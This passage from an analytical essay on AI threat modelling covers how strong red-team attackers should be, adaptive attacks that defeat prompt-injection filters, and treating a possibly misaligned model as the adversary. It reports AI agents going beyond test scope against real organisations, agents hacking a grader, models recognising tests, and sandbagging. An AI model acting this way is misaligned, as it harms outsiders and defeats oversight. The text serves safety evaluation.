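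An attacker's average success across all the targets rose almost in a straight line with its capability. A given attacker's success fell sharply once the target became more capable than it was. A developer who tests each new model with last year's attacking model may therefore see steady improvement, even if the new model does no better against this year's attackers. The formula also implies that a model already in use becomes easier to break as better attackers appear.

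Capability was not the only factor in how well models resisted attack. Three early Llama models from Meta resisted strong attackers far better than the trend predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues had to leave them out of the general curve. They take this as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer. Newer models may be both more capable and better safety-trained than older ones, in which case the curve partly reflects the training.

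Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, but this is their least certain conclusion. They represented a human attacker by a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, although their results suggest that knowledge of social science matters more for persuading a model than knowledge of science and mathematics. Human red-teamers can also use AI models. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the hardest of 24 models and 11.4% against the easiest. At a 0.3% success rate, 230 independent attempts would give about even odds of at least one success, so developers still have reason to hire people.

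### Realistic attackers and relaxed tests

Giving the test attacker more attempts, more ability and more room to adapt makes a test harder to pass, but it can also make the attacker less like anyone the developer will face. Some researchers think the field has gone too far in this direction.

*How (not) to hack AI?*, a workshop talk from 2025, accepted that worst-case attackers with advanced optimisation methods have their place, but objected that they took up too much of the research, with little thought about whether the jailbreaks they found mattered for safety. It also said that researchers had mostly ignored a very common kind of attacker, who uses a whole conversation instead of a single message, and that many tests counted answers as harmful even when companies' current policies allowed them.

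In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), Wang, Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, argue that an attacker on a hosted model should get a limited number of attempts, because the developer can close accounts and repair weaknesses. They also distrust attack success rates reported on their own. A red team that makes one successful attempt and stops will report a 100% success rate, while one that also makes 99 unsuccessful attempts will report 1%, even though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases.

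Closing accounts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 10% chance that the developer closes the account. Someone with one account has about a 12% chance of succeeding before losing it. Someone with ten accounts has about a 73% chance, nearly as high as with 100 unrestricted attempts. Closing accounts therefore works well against the casual misuser but does little against the persistent group, unless the developer can tell that the ten accounts belong together.

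Making the test attacker more realistic can also make it stronger. Wang and colleagues want tests of open models to let the attacker retrain the model. Real attacks may also take longer than the tests do. None of the benchmarks covered by *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* includes an attack that builds up over several sessions.

The main argument for giving test attackers more than real attackers have is that it may reveal what later attackers will manage. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on a model that scored 70% on questions about hazardous biology. Eight methods meant to remove that knowledge lowered the score to between 24% and 32%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

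They then tried to bring the knowledge back. The best of five ordinary attacks, which change only what the user sends, raised the scores to between 27% and 39%. When attackers could alter the model itself, the scores rose to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight removal methods, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there. The eighth method held the score to 36%, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluently.

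The second set of results can be relevant even to a hosted model, which users can't alter. Che and colleagues found that the success of attacks on the model itself helped to predict the success of ordinary attacks, and could give a conservative estimate of it. The ordinary attacks stood in for ones nobody has invented yet, because the models hadn't been trained against them. How well they represent future attacks is uncertain, and the experiments used fairly small models.

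The results support using relaxed tests as a warning, but not as a condition for offering a hosted service. If a developer required a model to withstand any alteration, only one of the eight methods would come close, and it would ruin the product. But a developer who ignored the test might believe the knowledge was gone when it was only hard to reach. Wang and colleagues concede part of this, saying that access to a model's internals may help developers make it more robust before they offer it as a hosted service.

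For the screening service, a sensible release test would give the attacker the persistent group's budget, several accounts and full freedom to adapt. Before relying on account closures, the developer would need to check how quickly it notices a determined attacker and whether one harmful answer is enough to do the damage, since closing the account afterwards won't take the answer back. A separate relaxed test would help the developer judge how long the first result is likely to hold. For a model with downloadable weights, the two tests are largely the same, because real attackers can alter the model too.

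### Counting false alarms

A defence's success against attacks means little without its false alarm rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, because a service that refuses every request stops every attacker. In the screening example, a false alarm occurs when the pharmacist asks about an overdose and gets no answer.

Nasr and colleagues measured how many legitimate tasks an agent could still complete with each defence against prompt injection. These are some of their results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

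| Added defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard has a perfect score against the fixed attack, but the other two columns show that it nearly halved the number of legitimate tasks completed and let most adaptive attacks through. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such filters would keep even this advantage once adjusted to an acceptable rate of false alarms, though they still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

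A filter with a low rate of false alarms can still turn away many honest users, because most users are honest. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 95 attacks and turn away about 10,000 honest requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A stricter setting that catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5% will stop four more attacks a day and turn away about 40,000 more honest requests.

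Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm those four attacks would do. It might be worthwhile if they would produce help with a chemical weapon, but hardly if they would produce an insulting poem. The 95% and 99% figures also have to come from a test with a suitable attacker. If an adaptive attacker gets through either setting almost every time, the 40,000 honest users bear the burden of a defense that stops only people who send obvious attacks.

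The trade-off persists in recent models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in a set of hacking-related coding tests, its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Reporting only the first result would have made the change look like a pure improvement.

Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should always measure safety and excessive refusal together, and say that few defences have been thoroughly tested for both. Measuring refusals needn't add much work, since it usually takes only one answer per harmless question, whereas a strong attack may take hundreds of attempts. A good question for this test looks alarming but is clearly harmless, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. If a question could serve either a harmful or a harmless purpose, developers may reasonably disagree about whether the model should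 answer.

To compare two defences fairly, a developer can adjust both to block the same share of honest requests, perhaps one in 200, and then give the same adaptive attacker the same budget against each. Repeating the test at one in 50 and one in 1,000 would show how much protection the developer gains by blocking more honest requests. If the stricter settings hardly slow the attacker down, the developer can choose a looser one and answer more honest requests, such as a pharmacist's question.

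## Treating the AI model itself as the adversary

Even a developer that screens every customer faces an adversary if its own AI model works against it. A model is misaligned if it has aims or habits that its developer did not intend. The danger is greatest where people give a model access to important code and decisions, as AI companies do internally. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, examined this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

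This adversary is harder to assess than a human one. Analysts know roughly what a burglar or a spy wants, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Any conclusion applies only to the current model, which a stronger one will probably replace within months.

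### Assuming hostile aims or estimating their likelihood

The most conservative assumption is that the model is hostile and will take any chance to do harm. A safety argument that starts from this assumption doesn't depend on alignment tests, so it still holds if the model has passed them by deception. But the assumption can rule out a very useful model.

Suppose a model's work on a company's software is worth 100 units, and a hostile model would do 10,000 units of harm. Checking the work costs 10 units and prevents 90% of the harm. If *h* is the probability that the model is hostile, the company's expected gain is 100 − 10,000*h* without checks, 90 − 1,000*h* with them, and 0 if it doesn't use the model. A company that assumes hostility (*h* = 1) can't use the model unless it finds checks that prevent more than 99.1% of the harm. A company that estimates *h* should use the model with the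 existing checks if *h* is between about 0.11% and 9%. A rough estimate may therefore be enough, but the company needs evidence that *h* is below 9%.

The misbehaviour seen so far seems to fall short of hostility. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

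Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, none of which requires a lasting wish to hurt anyone.

A guarantee against a hostile model would also cover an over-eager one, but a test might not, because a red team playing a patient schemer may never try the careless things an over-eager model might do. In February 2026, Anthropic used a broader threat model for Opus 4.6 that included persistent dangerous goals, goals that appear only in some situations, and innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. There is still a case for keeping the hostile model on the list even if *h* looks small, for the same reason that the IAEA warns against dropping a capable adversary just because it seems to lack a motive.

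AI control evaluations test whether safeguards would hold against a hostile model. They deliberately give the simulated model generous affordances, though a leading proponent now thinks only about half of such research should do so. The UK AI Security Institute found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%, depending on the simulated attacker.

### Whether copies act together

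A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. The copies have the same weights, so if one behaves badly in some situation, others in that situation probably will too, without any agreement between them. A dishonest employee who wants help, by contrast, has to recruit colleagues, and any of them might report the plot.

Whether copies of a model act together affects how much one copy's approval of another's work is worth. Suppose a copy that reviews code misses 10% of the faults. Two reviewers who make independent mistakes would both miss only 1%, but two that miss the same faults would still miss 10%. A developer who assumes that copies act together can't count a second copy's review as an extra safeguard, and has to use a different model or a person instead, which is usually slower or more expensive.

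Recent incidents make it hard to assume that each copy acts alone. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In another case, agents communicated with each other despite restrictions. But these agents were being evaluated on tasks that people had set, so the incidents don't show that copies would cooperate towards their own aim. An analyst could reasonably assume that copies will make the same choices in the same situation, and treat whether they can coordinate a long plan as a separate question.

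### What the model knows

Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows the whole design, also seems sensible when the attacker is an AI model. The model may have been trained on descriptions of common safeguards, and it may have worked on its developer's systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use a strong internal model to write software and generate training data.

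Unlike cryptographers, AI developers lose a good deal by assuming a well-informed adversary. If they assume that the model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in a test is only weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims. A test exposes such a model 90% of the time, unless the model recognises the test and behaves well. A model without harmful aims always passes. A pass then lowers the chance of harmful aims to about 1% if the model cannot recognise the test, but leaves it at 10% if a harmful model would always recognise the test and behave well.

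| Chance that a harmful model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 55% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 91% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the developer has learned nothing from the test. This was the main disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 in March. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment test results. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

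A developer who gives tests no weight has to rely more on experience from actual use, which may come too late to prevent harm. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if people had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is only as reliable as the search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems but missed a fourth. The fourth, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened during a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

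A model can also be wrong about its situation. In all four incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the model to the real internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid. A threat model should therefore include AI models that mistake real use for a test, as well as those that recognise tests.

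### How far ability may exceed the measured level

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and the tests didn't yield one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

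Tests can underestimate what a model could do, or what human misusers could do with it, because evaluators don't try hard enough. A misaligned model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can allow for both by assuming that the model is already as capable as its expected successor. The safeguards will then be ready before anyone needs them, but they make the current model less useful to staff in order to guard against abilities it may not have. If the developer assumes a large enough margin, the imagined model defeats every safeguard, and the developer can't use the real one at all.

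The margin doesn't have to be the same for every ability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Mythos Preview model, looked specifically at opaque reasoning (reasoning that people can't read), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. If a new model were much better at programming but hardly better at keeping secrets, a developer could let it do more programming without assuming that it had become a much stronger adversary. However, the developer would need good tests of secret keeping, and a deceptive model would have the most reason to deliberately fail those tests.

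### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents the company's argument about misalignment as eight claims. It mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several of the others concern different kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
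|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Anthropic is less confident that its safeguards would stop the strongest adversary, a model with severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, so in this case the argument depends more on the model not being misaligned.

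Anthropic gives four reasons to think that such misalignment is very unlikely. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each suggest that it is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and the specific training of these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together these reasons could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which could affect both its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the new ones.

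The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find mistakes, but Claude's approval can't count for much in an analysis that treats Claude as a possible adversary.

Anthropic raised its overall risk estimate from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic concedes versions of several criticisms in the report without changing its conclusions. Cotra complains that AI companies in general make safety claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

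### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

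Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic but accepted much less of the argument for it.

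The review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but redacted nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the company's review.

### What happens as capability rises

A simplified version of the argument multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{hostile}) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{hostile}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail} \mid \text{hostile and able}).$$

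If METR is right, the risk was low mainly because the second probability was low. With invented figures, a more capable model could change the result like this:

| | Hostile | Able | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 5% | 1% | 20% | 1 in 10,000 |
| More able, with nothing else changed | 5% | 50% | 20% | 1 in 200 |
| More able, and also harder to test and monitor | 10% | 50% | 60% | 3 in 100 |

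The last row is more worrying. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, so a pass rules out less and the developer has to raise its estimate of the model's hostility. The model may also be better at avoiding detection. All three parts of the argument can therefore weaken together, even though they look like separate lines of defence.

The protection that comes from a model's limited ability may also disappear quickly. In a pilot risk report on its Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that require a model to act reliably and escape detection over a long period, but less against harms from a single action. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps, and a mistake at any of them exposes it. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the plan about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the plan about 61% of the time, while its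 chance of completing a one-step harm rises only from 95% to 99%.

More capable models were already in use when METR's review appeared. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic considered Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been. Axios reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. Withholding a model from the public protects against people who would misuse it, but much less against a misaligned model that the company's own staff use heavily. Anthropic's report treats catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

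If models speed up AI research, their successors will arrive sooner. Anthropic's report treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a sign that this speedup may be becoming dangerous, and Anthropic concluded in August that it had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

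Once a model's abilities no longer limit the harm it could do, a developer can limit its access instead. The model behind the screening service could answer customers' questions without being able to change the company's software. This would protect the software even if the alignment tests were wrong, as long as the restriction held. But the staff would lose the model's help with programming, which may be one of its most valuable uses.

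## Writing the assumption down and revising it

The developer of the screening service has decided which misusers to plan for, how hard the test attacker may try and how far to trust its own model. Different people made these decisions, and some will have left by the time anyone questions the result. A one-page record lets a later manager see which adversary the developer tested the service against and what would make the test out of date.

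### A one-page record

This record covers the service under strict screening, in the same invented units as the payoff table.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months after the test, a group that fits this description can do at most 20 units of harm with the service |
| Goal | Getting help with a serious harm when the service ought to refuse |
| Knowledge | The main concepts of the harmful field, and whatever the group learns about the screening from its refusals |
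| Access | Many customer accounts, but not the weights, the company's network or its staff |
| Ability | Practised use of existing AI products, ordinary computers and public software |
| Effort | Four to twelve people with up to $50,000 and six months, who change approach after each refusal |
| Test | A red team with the same access and $158,000, which allows for costs falling tenfold a year |
| Excluded: state-level team | The service adds only 10 units to the harm it could do anyway. No government has agreed to stop it, so the chief executive answers for the risk |
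| Excluded: thieves who want the weights | The head of security answers for them, under a separate threat model |
| Excluded: the AI model itself | The head of research answers for it and limits what it can reach |
| Result for the casual misuser | Light screening is enough and leaves 90 units of usefulness |
| Result for the persistent group | Strict screening cuts the harm from 190 units to 20, and costs 5 units of usefulness |
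| Result for the state-level team | Neither kind of screening stops it. Withholding the service would, at a cost of all 90 units |
| Review | In six months, or at once if the group does more than 20 units of harm, a free model offers the same help, an excluded adversary appears, or somebody proposes looser screening |

The claim has an end date and a named adversary because "safe" means little without them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

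*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators need evaluators to state their assumptions. It distinguishes existing AI models from future ones, because evaluators can only infer what future models will do. The same distinction applies to the adversary. The $50,000 describes the group today, while the $158,000 is a prediction about what the group will be able to buy in six months. If the prediction is wrong, the developer can correct that figure without changing the rest.

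Before the test, the developer should fill in everything except the results. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers write before a trial, which make it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Suppose the red team breaks the screening on its 800th attempt. Somebody will probably suggest that real attackers would have given up after 50. They may be right, but if the record already allows six months of attempts, they have to argue for changing the record.

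The results also need a "not ruled out" category, because recording only pass or fail would hide inconclusive findings. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

Anthropic's August risk report already contains many of these entries, though it has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. Anthropic lists the report's limitations and the changes to its policy since the previous report. It also includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims it has to defend. A company that doesn't have to defend such a claim can argue carefully about every adversary on its list without explaining why the list is complete.

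Outsiders need some of this information too. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) advises evaluators to publish enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use their results. A public copy of the record could include the full description of the adversary but leave out how the red team succeeded.

Old versions of the assumption should stay available after a revision. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a dated archive of the company's former safety goals. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses). It explained that it might one day have to stop misusers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. It marked the goal as complete in October, after comparing an automated red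 team with the bounties it had run since April. Readers can still find the original wording in the archive, including why Anthropic wanted a stronger test attacker.

### Signs of a bad choice

Some mistakes about the adversary show up in test results or later events. Each sign can also have another explanation, so the developer should check for one before changing the record.

| Sign | Case | Other explanation |
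|---|---|---|
| Too strong: every design fails, so the test ranks nothing | Steinhardt's adversary, who decides what each new photograph shows and so defeats every learning method | All the designs really are bad |
| Too strong: its traits could not occur together | The combination the IAEA warns against, with the largest group and the most secretive planning | Something new, such as AI agents, lets a few people do the work of many |
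| Too weak: results collapse when it adapts | The defence that let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks and 96% of an adaptive search | Real attackers can't make that many attempts |
| Too weak: its limits match what the defender can afford | The vehicle bomb in the 2003 nuclear revision, which ended up at the size the industry proposed | The evidence happens to support the same limit |
| Too weak: incidents exceed it | The test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations | The incident involved an adversary the developer had knowingly excluded |

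If every design fails, the developer can remove the adversary's advantages one at a time until some designs pass. Suppose all the designs fail against a group with $1 million and an accomplice inside the company, and still fail when the group has only $50,000. If half of them pass once the accomplice is removed, the developer learns that the accomplice matters more than the money. If every design passes, the developer can add advantages one at a time until some fail.

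Incidents are the hardest sign to explain away, but they come late. In the Mythos 5 case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given several models the same challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* records that an agent acted against outsiders without authorisation in ten of the 122 total runs. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. It seems to have thought of the agents as stand-ins for someone attacking the simulated target, and to have given too little thought to the danger they posed to everyone else.

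AISI found the problem on 28 July 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It was ready to resume most testing about two months later. An evaluator that had listed agents' effects on outsiders among its review triggers might have made some of these changes sooner and without the pause.

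### Two test networks in one year

An assumption can also go out of date without any mistake or incident. AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges, and its 2026 results show how quickly this can happen.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

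That range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version of Mythos later solved AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

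AISI next spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with much stronger security and no planted way in. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

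*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that made the attack easier than it would be on a real network of this kind. The machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended. However, AISI thought better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve the models' results.

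The December result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker with these models could do. The router mistake also shows why a record should describe the access the test attacker actually had, which may differ from what the testers planned. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". Irregular's and AISI's findings may be compatible, because the two organizations didn't necessarily mean the same thing by a hardened target.

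Even with these reservations, a threat model written in April would need revising. At that time, a company could reasonably have written that AI models sometimes break into weakly defended networks, and that nobody knew how they would do against stronger ones. By December, two models had broken into a much stronger network on every attempt, although nobody was actively defending it.

### A fixed budget buys more every year

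GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. RAND's budget for a professional opportunist is $10,000, which would pay for about 59 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra or 23 with GPT-6 Astra.

These prices are for models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which the public can't normally use. That protection may not last long. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so if the more recent gap holds, a comparable open model may be available to download between about March and June 2027. A developer whose threat model depends on such abilities staying behind safeguards should schedule a review for March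 2027.

A fixed dollar budget in a threat model becomes outdated as AI gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an adversary whose budget is still listed as $10,000 in two years will be able to buy AI that costs $1.69 million today, which is more than the budget RAND assigns to a crime syndicate.

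The persistent group's test budget needs correcting too. The record allowed for costs falling tenfold a year, and a 13-fold fall raises the budget for a six-month period from $158,000 to about $180,000. The difference is small, but Roodman and Bye also found that prices fall much faster when a level of performance is new:

| Age of the ability | Fall in cost per year | Test budget to cover six months |
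|---|---|---|
| New | 75-fold | $433,000 |
| Average | 13-fold | $180,000 |
| Two years old | 4.7-fold | $108,000 |

If the developer is worried about something that models have only just learned to do, $158,000 is probably too little.

These estimates may not carry over exactly to misuse. The five benchmarks in the full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), cover mathematics, science and games. One reader of the shorter article objected that finished work also requires retries and checking, and expected its total cost to fall more slowly. A group might also spend half its money on accounts and equipment, which won't become 13 times cheaper next year.

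The developer could describe the adversary by what it can accomplish instead of by a budget in dollars, as RAND does when it compares an operation to the work of a given number of people. That description stays accurate for longer. But as prices fall, more people will match it, so the developer has to revise the probabilities instead.

### Rerunning the example

Suppose cheap AI agents let some casual misusers keep trying for months and learn from every refusal. If a tenth of them now fit the description of the persistent group, the probabilities change from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. With the original payoffs, the expected values are

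$$\text{light: } 0.81(90) + 0.18(-100) + 0.01(-300) = 51.9,$$

$$\text{strict: } 0.81(85) + 0.18(65) + 0.01(-215) = 78.4.$$

Strict screening was already the better choice, but its lead grows from 11.2 to 26.5 units of expected value because light screening loses 17.1 units while strict screening loses only 1.8.

A developer that already uses strict screening has no reason to change, but one that uses light screening may have to. If switching would cost 20 units in engineering work and lost customers, it is worth doing now, though it wasn't before. A developer that follows minimax would make the same choice as before, because the list of adversaries hasn't changed.

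A review can also justify weaker protection. Suppose somebody publishes a free model that lets the persistent group do part of its harm without the service. If the developer counts only marginal harm, strict screening remains the better choice until the group could do about 167 of its 190 units of harm with the free model. Beyond that point, the additional harm that strict screening prevents is too small to justify turning away honest pharmacists. The developer would still have to consider whether its rivals are all reasoning the same way.

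No incident would alert the developer to this change, because the group would stop using the service, so the record lists a free model as a reason for review. The entry also addresses Herley's complaint about accumulating precautions, because it states in advance what observation would justify dropping one.
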